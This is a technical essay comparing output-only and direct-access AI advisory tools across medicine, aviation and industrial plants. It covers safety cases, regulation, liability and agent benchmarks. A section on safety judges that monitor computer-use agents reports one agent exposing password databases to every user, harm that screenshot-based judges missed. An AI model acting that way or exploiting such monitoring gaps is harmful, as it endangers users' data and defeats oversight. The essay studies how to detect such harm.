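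Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle of its nose. A flight management system combines the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Because a failure could be catastrophic, the team assigned the system to the most demanding safety class. Their network was trained on simulator images that included night scenes, yet its average squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions.

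The three properties then lead to three sets of demands:

- *Intent.* The requirements and the training data have to match the conditions that the system can be expected to meet.
- *Correctness.* The system has to pass tests on data that the development team has not used.
- *Innocuity.* Engineers can't point to the parts of a network that serve no requirement. They list the ways the network could fail, and each needs a safeguard in the network's own software or in whatever receives its output.

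In the runway example, one safeguard requires the flight management system to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. But if darkness made all three networks wrong in the same way, their estimates would agree and the system would not announce a failure.

Paul and colleagues assume that images go through exactly the same processing in development, testing and use, and that somebody verifies this processing separately. An output-only assistant would have trouble meeting either assumption. For a polyp detector, much of the processing happens inside another company's equipment, and the hospital can change the settings. The detector's maker would need that company's cooperation or a reliable way to notice changes in the picture.

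At the other end, a doctor receives the output. A maker can require software to respond after ten cycles, but no requirement can make a doctor notice a missing marker, so trials with people have to take the place of software verification. Cosmo's repeated use of the same 150 test videos would also be harder to defend under the correctness demand, because its developers have seen earlier results on them.

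The scheme is probably most useful to an add-on maker for finding assumptions about equipment it doesn't control. The scheme can't yet provide a failure rate. Paul and colleagues leave open how to calculate one for a neural network, and how to test whether a data set represents complicated operating conditions.

### The report for the UK nuclear regulator

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned a broader study, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), from the consultancy Adelard. The study is advice to the regulator and has no legal force. It starts from the view that engineers are very unlikely to gain enough confidence in an AI component itself, so the safety case has to justify the whole system around it.

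Adelard distinguishes tools that provide information from tools that provide advice. It classes software that highlights a person on a security camera as providing advice, so a polyp detector would count too. Advice is harder to justify because operators can usually check information against other sources, but it is hard to establish everything a tool might advise and why.

A developer can then make one of three arguments about each hazard:

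1. The AI's failure would not cause harm.
2. Something else, automatic or human, would prevent the harm.
3. The AI prevents greater risks than it creates.

The safety case for an adviser in a plant with an independent shutdown system could rely mainly on the second argument. The case for a polyp detector relies more on the third, because the detector leads to some unnecessary removals but helps doctors find more adenomas.

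The developer must also show that the remaining risk is *as low as reasonably practicable*. A tool that does no harm may still fail this test if a conventional alternative would be better. Adelard remarks that even a random number generator can be safe if its output stays within safe limits.

Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors that detect unfamiliar input, because they depend on the training data and share many of the network's weaknesses. It also warns against treating a model's confidence value as a probability in a reliability calculation. After any change to the model or its training, developers should expect new errors in seemingly unrelated places and may have to repeat the hazard analysis as well as the tests.

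The most awkward demand for an output-only assistant is that the safety case must show that operators have the time, experience and knowledge to recognise wrong output. Adelard notes that an organisation may buy AI to speed up work or employ less-skilled staff. Either would make operators less able to catch errors, and an advisory tool depends on them to do so.

### When US law treats advice as a medical device

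In US medicine, the first legal hurdle is to establish whether the software is a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's non-binding interpretation of a law that exempts some software for health professionals. To be exempt, the software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type test, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
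2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

A polyp detector fails the first criterion, and the FDA names CADe as an example of software that does. The criterion depends on the type of input, and the guidance makes no exception for software that gets the input from a video socket or by photographing a screen. Photographing an ECG instead of connecting to the machine would therefore presumably not help a maker avoid regulation.

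Whether software that reads numbers from a screen counts as a medical device depends on how often it takes a reading. A single blood pressure result is medical information, but repeated measurements form a pattern. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript, gives the full list of examples. One is software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings and warns of a patient's decline, which the FDA considers a device. An assistant that reads a bedside monitor for the same purpose would therefore be one too.

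The fourth criterion, the independent-review test, requires more than a short explanation beside the advice. The FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, the inputs, and the data quality those inputs need. It also recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and that the output point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data. One of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, was trained on 100,000 cases but fails the test because doctors can't tell which inputs it used or what influenced its recommendation.

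An output-only assistant would have difficulty with the point about data quality, because it can't warn the doctor that a number is out of date if the display shows old and new numbers the same way.

Software for urgent decisions can't pass the independent-review test, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA also expects automation bias to increase when people have to act quickly. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts the risk of future heart problems from a few ordinary measurements, but the same software would be a device if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. The guidance leaves a large gap between such cases, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as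 time-critical.

A product that fails one of these criteria can still be sold, but the FDA's device rules apply to it, and these are quite specific for polyp detectors.

### The special controls for polyp detectors

The order in the Federal Register that created the legal category for GI Genius also set its *special controls*, the requirements that every device of this type must meet. They appear in US regulations as 21 CFR 876.1520:

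- Clinical testing must show that the device detects lesions as intended, and must evaluate all adverse events.
- Bench testing must cover the algorithm's standalone performance, loss of image quality pixel by pixel, delay from drawing the markers, and delay of the live video.
- A usability assessment must show that the intended users can operate the device safely and correctly.
- Any hardware must pass electrical, electromagnetic, mechanical and thermal safety tests.
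- The maker must provide software verification, validation and a hazard analysis, with a description of the path the video takes.
- The labelling must include compatibility information and summaries of the test results. It must warn against over-reliance and against using the device for diagnosis.

These controls cover much of the evidence for the first two claims in the tree, but less of the evidence for the third. They require clinical testing, but they don't explicitly require the maker to test how doctors respond to wrong advice or to measure doctors' unaided skill. They also don't set pass marks or require the maker to track changes to the processor after the sale. A detector could meet every requirement and still leave several doubts in the table unresolved.

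### European rules for aircraft and medical devices

European aviation regulators are still developing rules for AI. According to Tan's summary, a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates Level 1, in which AI assists a human, from Level 2, in which humans and AI work as a team. An assistant that reads a cockpit display and leaves every action to the pilot would fairly clearly belong in Level 1. The runway system, which steers the aircraft, would be at Level 2 or above.

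EASA opened consultation on its first formal proposal for AI rules in November 2025. According to Tan, ED-324, the joint industry standard for developing machine-learning software, is still a draft. The maker of a cockpit assistant can therefore see roughly what evidence EASA will want but can't yet design to a finished standard.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the main text on oversight for medical devices. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. A polyp detector would normally count as high-risk because EU device law requires an outside body to assess such software. These duties don't yet bind the maker of a polyp detector. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for such products, and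 the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to move it to August 2028.

An advisory tool meets part of Article 14 almost automatically, since a doctor can ignore a green square. Stopping the system takes more thought with pass-through, because the stop button must remove the markers and leave the video running. Automation bias is the hardest part to address. Tan cites a review which found that training alone does not prevent errors from automation bias. Evidence from tests with wrong or missing advice would be much more convincing than a warning and a training course.

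### Who answers for an error that starts in the display

Suppose a hospital installs an endoscopy processor update that shifts the colours slightly. The detector's software hasn't changed, but it begins to miss flat polyps, and a doctor overlooks one that it no longer marks. Doctors find the new picture good, so the processor still does what its maker promised.

Each of them could plausibly blame another. A reasonable division of the work of preventing such errors follows who is able to control each one:

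| What went wrong | Who should have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The display showed a false value or picture | The watched system's maker |
| The display was fine for people but differed from what the assistant's maker had tested | The assistant's maker, by stating the limits and detecting changes; the hospital or plant, by keeping to those limits |
| The assistant misread a correct display | The assistant's maker |
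| The operator followed wrong advice despite having the time and means to check it | The operator and the employer |

The watched system's maker is therefore primarily responsible for a false display, but the assistant's maker may share that responsibility. An operator might have investigated a suspicious number if the assistant had not treated it as normal. The US order for polyp detectors also supports shared responsibility, since it lists incompatibility with the hardware or data source among the risks of the detector itself.

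Legal liability is separate and depends on national law and contracts. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people use with it. The maker of an add-on would therefore struggle to argue that it did not need to consider processor updates. If several companies are liable for the same damage, an injured patient can claim the full amount from any of them.

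Unclear responsibility can also cause accidents. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) warn in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* that hazards can go unnoticed if nobody is clearly responsible for overseeing the technology. They reviewed 22 safety projects on AI and autonomous systems and found that only one, about AI for the Welsh ambulance service, used a method to study the wider workplace.

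Before installing the detector, a hospital can name one person to receive the processor maker's update notices, pass them to the detector's maker, and keep the detector off after an update until someone has checked it with the new picture.

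## Output access compared with direct access

A data connection would spare the hospital some of this work. The processor could report its software version and picture settings directly, and the detector could switch itself off after an untested update. But the detector's maker would have to show that the connection is harmless.

Whether a maker can assure an output-only assistant as reliably as one with direct access therefore depends on which of the three claims the maker needs to support. Output access usually makes it easier to prove that the tool leaves the watched system undisturbed. Direct access allows better advice, in principle, and removes some faults that would mislead both the operator and the tool. For the operator's decisions, the kind of access matters less than whether the operator can check the advice.

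### Why direct access should give better advice

A direct-access tool that receives all of the watched system's internal values, including everything the system uses to draw its display, can reproduce that display, ignore the rest of the data and give the same advice as any output-only tool. The best possible direct-access tool therefore can't be worse than the best possible output-only tool.

In symbols, let S be the internal state and D = f(S) the display that the system draws from it. An output-only tool applies some rule r to the display. A direct-access tool can apply any rule g to the state, and r(f(S)) is one of those rules. Hence

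best score of any g(S) ≥ best score of any r(f(S))

Direct access does strictly better when two states look identical on the screen but require different advice. In the earlier tank example, a tool that sees only a single screenshot can be right at most nine times out of ten, while a tool that reads the sensor's failure flag can be right every time.

The argument holds only if the data connection carries everything the display shows, and real connections seldom do. If a colonoscope's data link carried its settings but not its video, a polyp detector could not use it. Software on a phone or computer has a similar problem because, as *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026) notes, apps don't make all the content on the screen available as text. When the data leave out something the display shows, a tool with direct access can't fully imitate an output-only tool, and the output-only tool may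 be better.

### Why the best possible tool may be hard to assure

The imitation argument is about the best tool anyone could build, but assurance is about the actual tool, which may contain mistakes. Each extra input needs a connection, a unit, a time stamp and a rule for missing values, and the maker has to test all of them. Suppose each connection independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of carrying the wrong value because somebody set it up incorrectly. The chance of at least one such mistake is 0.6% with six inputs and 26% with 300.

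Combinations of signals are harder still, because twenty on/off signals can combine in more than a million ways and the training data will contain only a few of them. A neural network may learn a pattern that holds for those few combinations but fails for others.

A maker can avoid much of this by connecting only the values that the task needs. Direct access also makes some tests easier, because the tool does not have to read numbers off a screen, where digits can be misread and gauges can be covered. Many plants store years of readings, so a maker can replay past incidents to a direct-access tool, whereas few sites will have recorded their screens for that long. When an engineer renames a value in a data feed, a direct-access tool will usually get an error message, whereas a tool that reads the screen gets none when the display's colours shift slightly.

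More access gives a maker more information to use, but also more ways to make mistakes. Experiments with computer-use agents, which operate software for people, illustrate this. These agents act as well as read, so the results apply only loosely to a tool that gives advice.

### Screenshots against structured data

Many programs provide an *accessibility tree*, a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen, for the screen readers that blind people use. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what this tree adds to screenshots. It used 2,910 short tasks on web pages, such as setting a date or filtering a table. A program checked the page's internal state to see whether the agent had succeeded. Each agent worked once with screenshots alone and once with screenshots plus the tree.

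| Model | Screenshots only | Screenshots and tree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 83.1% |

The tree helped most when a model was poor at working from pictures. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with the tree, even though it still had the screenshots. This doesn't contradict the imitation argument, because the two set-ups also differed in how the agent acted. The agent clicked on coordinates when it had only screenshots, but had to name an element from the list when it had the tree. The results therefore combine the benefits of seeing more and pointing more easily, and an adviser would gain only from seeing more.

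The averages also don't show how much clutter affects assistants that rely on screenshots. On uncluttered pages, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 86.1% of tasks with screenshots and 81.6% with the tree, compared with 72.6% and 82.3% on moderately cluttered pages. Across all the models, moderate clutter lowered the results by 14.3 points with screenshots and by only 0.2 points with the tree. A maker who tested an output-only assistant on uncluttered screens could easily conclude that structured data add nothing, and then sell the assistant to a control room with cluttered screens.

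*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. Aggarwal and Welleck wrote software for four robotics and video competitions, with tasks such as finding a place in a building or marking an object in a 3D scan. The same model could use the software through a screen or through text commands, with the same task inputs and operations.

| Competition task | Text commands | Screen |
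|---|---|---|
| Navigation from instructions | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Navigation with a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Marking parts of a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking objects in video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

Each competition is scored differently, but the gap is never more than four points, and using the screen gives the higher score in two of the four. Aggarwal and Welleck also cite evidence that the gap has narrowed over successive generations of models. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 with a success rate of 86.0% on a standard set of computer tasks. The model had no accessibility tree and could not act by writing code.

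This suggests that reading the screen is becoming a smaller handicap, but an assistant that does so is still limited to what the screen contains. Aggarwal and Welleck designed their screens for the agent and included everything it needed, whereas an output-only assistant has to use a display that somebody else designed for people.

### When the data connection is the weak part

In several experiments, agents with structured access did worse because the connection didn't cover the whole task. In *MCPWorld* (2025), agents completed 70.65% of tasks using the screen, 53.23% using functions that the programs offered through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting AI models to software), and 75.12% when they could use both. The agents limited to functions did worse largely because the programs didn't offer some of the functions they needed.

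*GUI vs. CLI* found the same on matched tasks. The best screen-only agent fully completed 59.1% of them, compared with 48.2% for the best agent that worked through text commands. After the researchers added missing commands, the text agent reached 69.3%. Which kind of access did better therefore depended on how much work had gone into the interface.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents on 45 phone tasks chosen because text commands should suit them, and the text agents scored 27 to 47 points higher than the screen agents. The screen agents did especially badly on tasks that spanned several apps, with none scoring above 11%, probably because they saw only one screenshot at each step. An assistant that sees one page of a plant's control system at a time would have the same difficulty.

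Structured data can also be wrong or missing. In the newer collection of app screens examined in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026), about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. For input controls, the share was 73%. *Tactile* (2026) adds that accessibility trees may be out of date or misleading, but also that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without revealing whether the button works.

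An accessibility tree is a poor stand-in for a plant's internal data in one respect. Developers write it for a small group of users and often neglect it, whereas a plant's control system depends on its own values. A well-kept plant feed should therefore have smaller gaps than an accessibility tree, but the assistant's maker would need to check this and may not get a feed at all. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on hospital paperwork, reports that the tree generally improved results but is often unavailable in real deployments. *OS-Omni* (2026) used screenshots alone in its main experiments because only screenshots were available on every platform.

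### Safety judges that look inside the system

A safety judge is a closer parallel to an advisory tool. It is a model that reviews what a computer-use agent did and reports whether the agent caused harm, but changes nothing itself. Researchers usually score it by F1, which combines the share of unsafe runs it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, where 100 is a perfect score.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Sentinel*, collected 204 recorded runs on Android phones, half of them unsafe. They compared a model that judged the screenshots with a system that combined a similar model and a simple program that checked records of the phone's internal state. The program computed a digital fingerprint of file details such as size, owner and time of last change, so it could detect an altered settings file that never appeared on the screen. It also searched the visible text for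 details such as card numbers. The combined system raised an alarm if either part did.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, F1 rose from 57.1 to 73.0. The published scores imply that the combination caught about 78 of the 102 unsafe runs, up from 54, while false alarms on the safe runs hardly changed, from about 33 to 34. With GPT-4o, F1 rose from 56.0 to 66.1, but accuracy stayed at 60.8% because the combination caught about 27 more unsafe runs and wrongly flagged about 27 more safe ones. Whether the added access was worthwhile for GPT-4o depends on how harmful a false alarm is.

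More access made other judges worse. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) let some judges run commands and open files on the live computer after an agent had finished. All the judges below used the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Judge | What it worked from | F1 for task completion | F1 for unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Last screenshot | 43.5 | 11.1 |
| ZeroGUI | All screenshots | 56.7 | 69.1 |
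| IRA | Live computer | 68.6 | 38.9 |
| VAGEN | Live computer | 68.7 | 29.4 |
| SCOUT | Live computer, with a safety checklist written first | 74.5 | 75.4 |

IRA and VAGEN were better than the screenshot judges at deciding whether the agent had finished its task, but much worse than ZeroGUI at detecting harm. They could look anywhere but lacked guidance on what to look for. SCOUT differs mainly by having the model first list possible harms in a separate step, without tools. When Chen and colleagues told the model to write the list and investigate within a single prompt, its F1 for unsafe runs fell to 53.1, below the best screenshot judge. With the single prompt, the model also produced only about 200 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning while writing the list, instead of about 1,600.

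The comparison is imperfect because the judges with live access assessed fresh runs, while the screenshot judges shared one recorded set. Chen and colleagues also adapted IRA and VAGEN, which were designed to check task completion. But these differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more, so the result is good evidence that a judge can perform worse when a developer gives it more access.

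The same study shows that some information is not available from the screen. In one file-permissions task, the agent made hidden password databases readable by every user of the computer. The screenshots did not show which files it had affected, but SCOUT found them by inspecting the system. SCOUT also used screenshots from earlier in the task, because a computer's final state may contain no record of a form the agent submitted.

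### Proving that the tool disturbs nothing

Output access has a clear advantage on the first claim if the assistant works from a split copy of the video, because most of the argument for that claim then rests on the wiring. Much of this advantage disappears with pass-through.

A direct connection needs a longer safety argument than access to displayed output. Even a read-only tool may send enough requests to slow a controller down, and the same software often manages both read and write permissions. A data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction, solves both problems at sites that have one.

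*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a control-room assistant with direct access to the system's data at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The assistant would help the staff who look after FIT, a detector that signals to the larger ALICE experiment when particles have collided. ALICE can't record physics data without FIT. The assistant would begin in read-only mode, with access to measurements, alarm histories and manuals. It would run on an isolated network, under the control system's existing user permissions, and log everything it did.

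The assistant subscribes to data and publishes its findings on the same network, so its findings appear on the operators' panels. In this design, "read-only" means that the assistant can't operate the equipment. The safety case would still have to show that its messages can't crowd out or imitate other messages.

In later versions, Mermer and colleagues also plan to add buttons for a few approved procedures, such as resetting certain circuit boards. An operator would see the exact commands and confirm them, and ordinary software would then check the state of the equipment before carrying them out. These barriers are sensible, but each one needs testing, and they are needed only because the connection can carry commands.

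### ALIAS and the two kinds of cockpit robot

ALIAS, a programme started by the US defence research agency DARPA, has tried both kinds of access in aviation. Its aim was to develop a removable kit that could take over much of a co-pilot's work in existing aircraft. The kits had to get their information from a cockpit that others had designed, but they also fly the aircraft, so they are not output-only assistants.

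Aurora Flight Sciences built a robot that works in the cockpit much as a person does. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Aircraft Automation System* describes cameras that read the instruments and mechanical parts that move the controls, with no invasive changes to the aircraft. Smithsonian Magazine's *Siri, Land the Plane* reports that Aurora aimed to adapt the robot to a new aircraft type within 30 days. The robot could then go into another aircraft of the same model in less than a day if the cockpits were identical. The requirement for identical cockpits defines an operating domain, much as a list of processors does for a polyp detector.

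Even Aurora's version had a direct link to the autopilot when it landed a simulated Boeing 737. A camera on the robot's arm checked that the switches and dials were in the right positions.

Sikorsky instead fitted its kit under the cabin floor and connected it to the aircraft's mechanical, electrical and diagnostic systems, according to DARPA's *ALIAS Pushes the Envelope on Aircraft Automation* (2016). Both companies flew their systems on two aircraft. DARPA reported that fitting and removing the kit did not affect airworthiness, which is the aviation equivalent of the first claim. DARPA then chose Sikorsky for the next phase.

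DARPA's announcement gives no reason for the choice, so the choice does not prove that direct access is safer. Price, flight performance or the company's experience with helicopters could have influenced the decision.

The system's later development shows how far direct integration can go. By 2018, the aim was to connect it to all the circuit breakers, switches and instruments of a Black Hawk helicopter, and its listed features included redundancy and software assurance to support certification with people on board (DARPA, 2018). In March 2026, the US Army received an experimental Black Hawk with Sikorsky's system (DARPA, 2026). *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes extensive modifications, including the replacement of mechanical flight controls with electronic ones. An adviser would need nothing like this, because much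 of the work lets the helicopter fly without a pilot. But the removable kit had become part of a rebuilt aircraft, and the Army was about to start months of tests on the aircraft as a whole.

### When the display misleads both

Direct access has its strongest safety argument when the display itself is wrong. Suppose that a display is wrong 0.1% of the time, and that a wrong display always misleads both the operator and the output-only tool. When the display is correct, the operator errs 2% of the time and the tool 5%, and these errors are unrelated. The chance that both are wrong is

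0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0020

or about 0.2%. An engineer who measured only the overall error rates would find 2.1% for the operator and 5.1% for the tool. Multiplying them, as if all the errors were independent, gives 0.107%. The true figure is nearly twice as high, and half of it comes from the rare wrong display.

Improving the tool makes the mistake in the calculation worse. If the tool erred on only 1% of correct displays, both would be wrong about 0.12% of the time, but multiplying the overall rates would give 0.023%, about a fifth of the true figure. Even a tool that read every correct display perfectly would not eliminate the 0.1%.

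Whether direct access removes this common-cause failure depends on where the false value starts.

| Where the fault starts | Output-only tool | Direct-access tool |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor | Misled along with the operator | Also misled, unless it reads a failure flag or a second sensor |
| A calculation in the control system | Misled along with the operator | Also misled if it reads the result, but not if it reads the original measurements |
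| The program that draws the display | Misled along with the operator | Gets the correct value |
| The tool's own connection | Wrong while the operator sees a correct display | Wrong while the operator sees a correct display |

If all the wrong displays in the example come from the drawing program, a direct-access tool with the same 5% error rate would lower the chance that both are wrong to about 0.105%. If half of them come from sensors that failed without a flag, the chance is about 0.15%. If all of them do, direct access does not lower the chance.

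The example also shows how many extra errors a data connection can cause before it stops being worthwhile. In the best case, where the drawing program is always to blame, the direct-access tool could be wrong 9.5% of the time and still do no worse on this measure than the output-only tool at 5%. Its errors would mostly occur while the operator had a correct display to check against. This helps only if the operator does check, because for someone who follows the tool without looking at the display, an error rate of 9.5% is worse than 5%.

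The third row of the table matters little in colonoscopy, because a flaw such as a dirty lens spoils the picture before it reaches the processor.

The maker of an output-only assistant cannot measure how often a display is wrong by looking only at the display. To support an error rate below 0.1%, the maker needs about 3,000 independent checks against another source, such as the internal data or a separate gauge, with no errors found.

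### What the operator can check

Direct access can make the third claim harder to support. An output-only tool bases its advice on a display that the operator can also see. A direct-access tool may use values from pages that nobody has open, so the operator has to find those values or accept the advice without checking it. The tool can show the values it used, but this helps only if the operator has time to read them.

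An assistant that Honeywell released in April 2026 illustrates the difficulty. It is built on the company's own plant control system and combines past data with live readings. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that, in pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes before they would have occurred. That time is valuable, but when the prediction appears, no alarm has sounded and the operator may see nothing wrong on the screen. The average lead time also doesn't show how many predictions were false, which largely determines whether operators will keep acting on them.

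Because Honeywell makes both the control system and the assistant, it can test a new version of one with the other before release. An add-on maker can't easily do this. But a mistake in Honeywell's shared software or documentation could affect both products at once.

The CERN assistant would help with a different weakness of displays. Mermer and colleagues describe an operator who sees an alarm and must work out, under time pressure, whether the cause is a communication glitch, a wrong setting or broken hardware. The evidence is spread across several programs, so a tool that captured only the alarm panel would miss most of it. The proposal reports no results yet. It plans to have operators mark each suggestion as correct, partly correct or incorrect, but a suggestion that misled the operator could be marked correct. It would be better to check a sample of suggestions against the cause eventually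 found.

### Checking the data against the screen

A hybrid tool compares the data feed with the display. If the feed gives a tank level of 62 while the screen shows 50, the tool can withhold its advice and warn the operator that the two disagree. The warning is more useful than advice based on the data alone, because an operator who sees 50 might dismiss advice that makes sense only at 62, whereas a warning about the display gives the operator a reason to check another gauge.

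The comparison can catch a frozen screen, a delayed feed or a connection to the wrong value, but not a failed sensor, because the two numbers would still match. In the earlier example, it addresses only the drawing program's share of the 0.1%, not the sensor's.

The comparison also needs a tolerance. Suppose the screen rounds to whole units, the level can change by 0.2 units a second, and the two readings may be three seconds apart. The readings can then differ by up to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 units without any fault, so a real error of one unit would go unnoticed.

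Misread digits cause false warnings. At the error rate of the bedside-monitor software described earlier, checking a single value once a minute would produce about 13 false disagreements a day. Requiring two disagreements in a row would reduce this to about one every eight days if the misreadings were independent. Often they won't be independent, because a number that is hard to read is probably still hard to read a minute later. Screenshots should produce fewer misreadings than photographs.

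Results from computer-use research favour hybrids, but not by a wide margin in every test. In *OS-Sentinel*, the combined judge had a higher F1 score than the screenshot judge on whole runs with every model tested. In *MCPWorld*, both kinds of access together raised success by less than five points over the screen alone, and the added functions made results worse on tasks of five to ten steps. Neither experiment tested simply comparing a number with its displayed image, which needs no AI beyond the digit reader and is much easier to verify than a neural network.

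The main drawback of a hybrid is that it has the assurance burdens of both designs. Its maker has to show that the data connection is harmless, that the tool reads the screen correctly, and that it behaves safely when the data and the screen disagree. Adding a split copy of the display to a tool that already has a data connection is a fairly small step, but adding a data connection to an output-only tool removes the simplest part of its safety case.

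A maker can get some of the benefit of direct access by using it only during testing. In a laboratory, engineers can record the internal values alongside the screen, measure how often the display is wrong or late, and score the assistant's advice against the true state. They remove the connection before the product goes on sale. Guan and colleagues tested their agents in much the same way, using a checking program with access to internal values that the agents never saw. Laboratory results hold only as long as the customer's display behaves like the one tested.

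### Which access is enough

No single feature of a task settles the choice, but these usually decide it:

| Question about the task | Output access may be enough if | Direct access is worth its cost if |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the facts that the decision needs? | In the picture in front of the operator | On closed pages, in failure flags or in past data |
| Where do false displays come from? | Mostly the sensor or camera | Often the program that draws the display |
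| What else does the operator have to go on? | Touch, a second gauge, a colleague on the spot | Only the same screen |
| How good is the data connection? | Missing, incomplete or undocumented | Complete, documented and physically one-way |
| How fast do important events pass? | Slowly enough for the capture to catch them | Faster than the screen updates |
| Who controls changes to the display? | Someone who will warn the assistant's maker | Someone who won't, while the data format stays fixed |

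An adviser that diagnoses faults in a plant meets most of the conditions for direct access, and a read-only channel may already exist. The case for direct access is less clear for a tool that watches a hospital monitor for signs that a patient is getting worse. The vital signs are on the screen, but a nurse who is away from the bed has little other information, and a false reading could mislead both the nurse and the tool. A data link would be better where the monitor offers one. Otherwise, the maker could offer an output-only tool with a narrower claim and an instruction to check the patient before acting.

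If the required failure rate is very low, neither kind of access is enough by itself. Direct access removes doubts about whether the value was read correctly, but the network that turns the value into advice is still just as hard to assure.

Besides the picture, a polyp detector needs little more than the type of light and the processor's settings and software version. The processor's maker could supply these without a data connection by showing them as a small code in a corner of the video.
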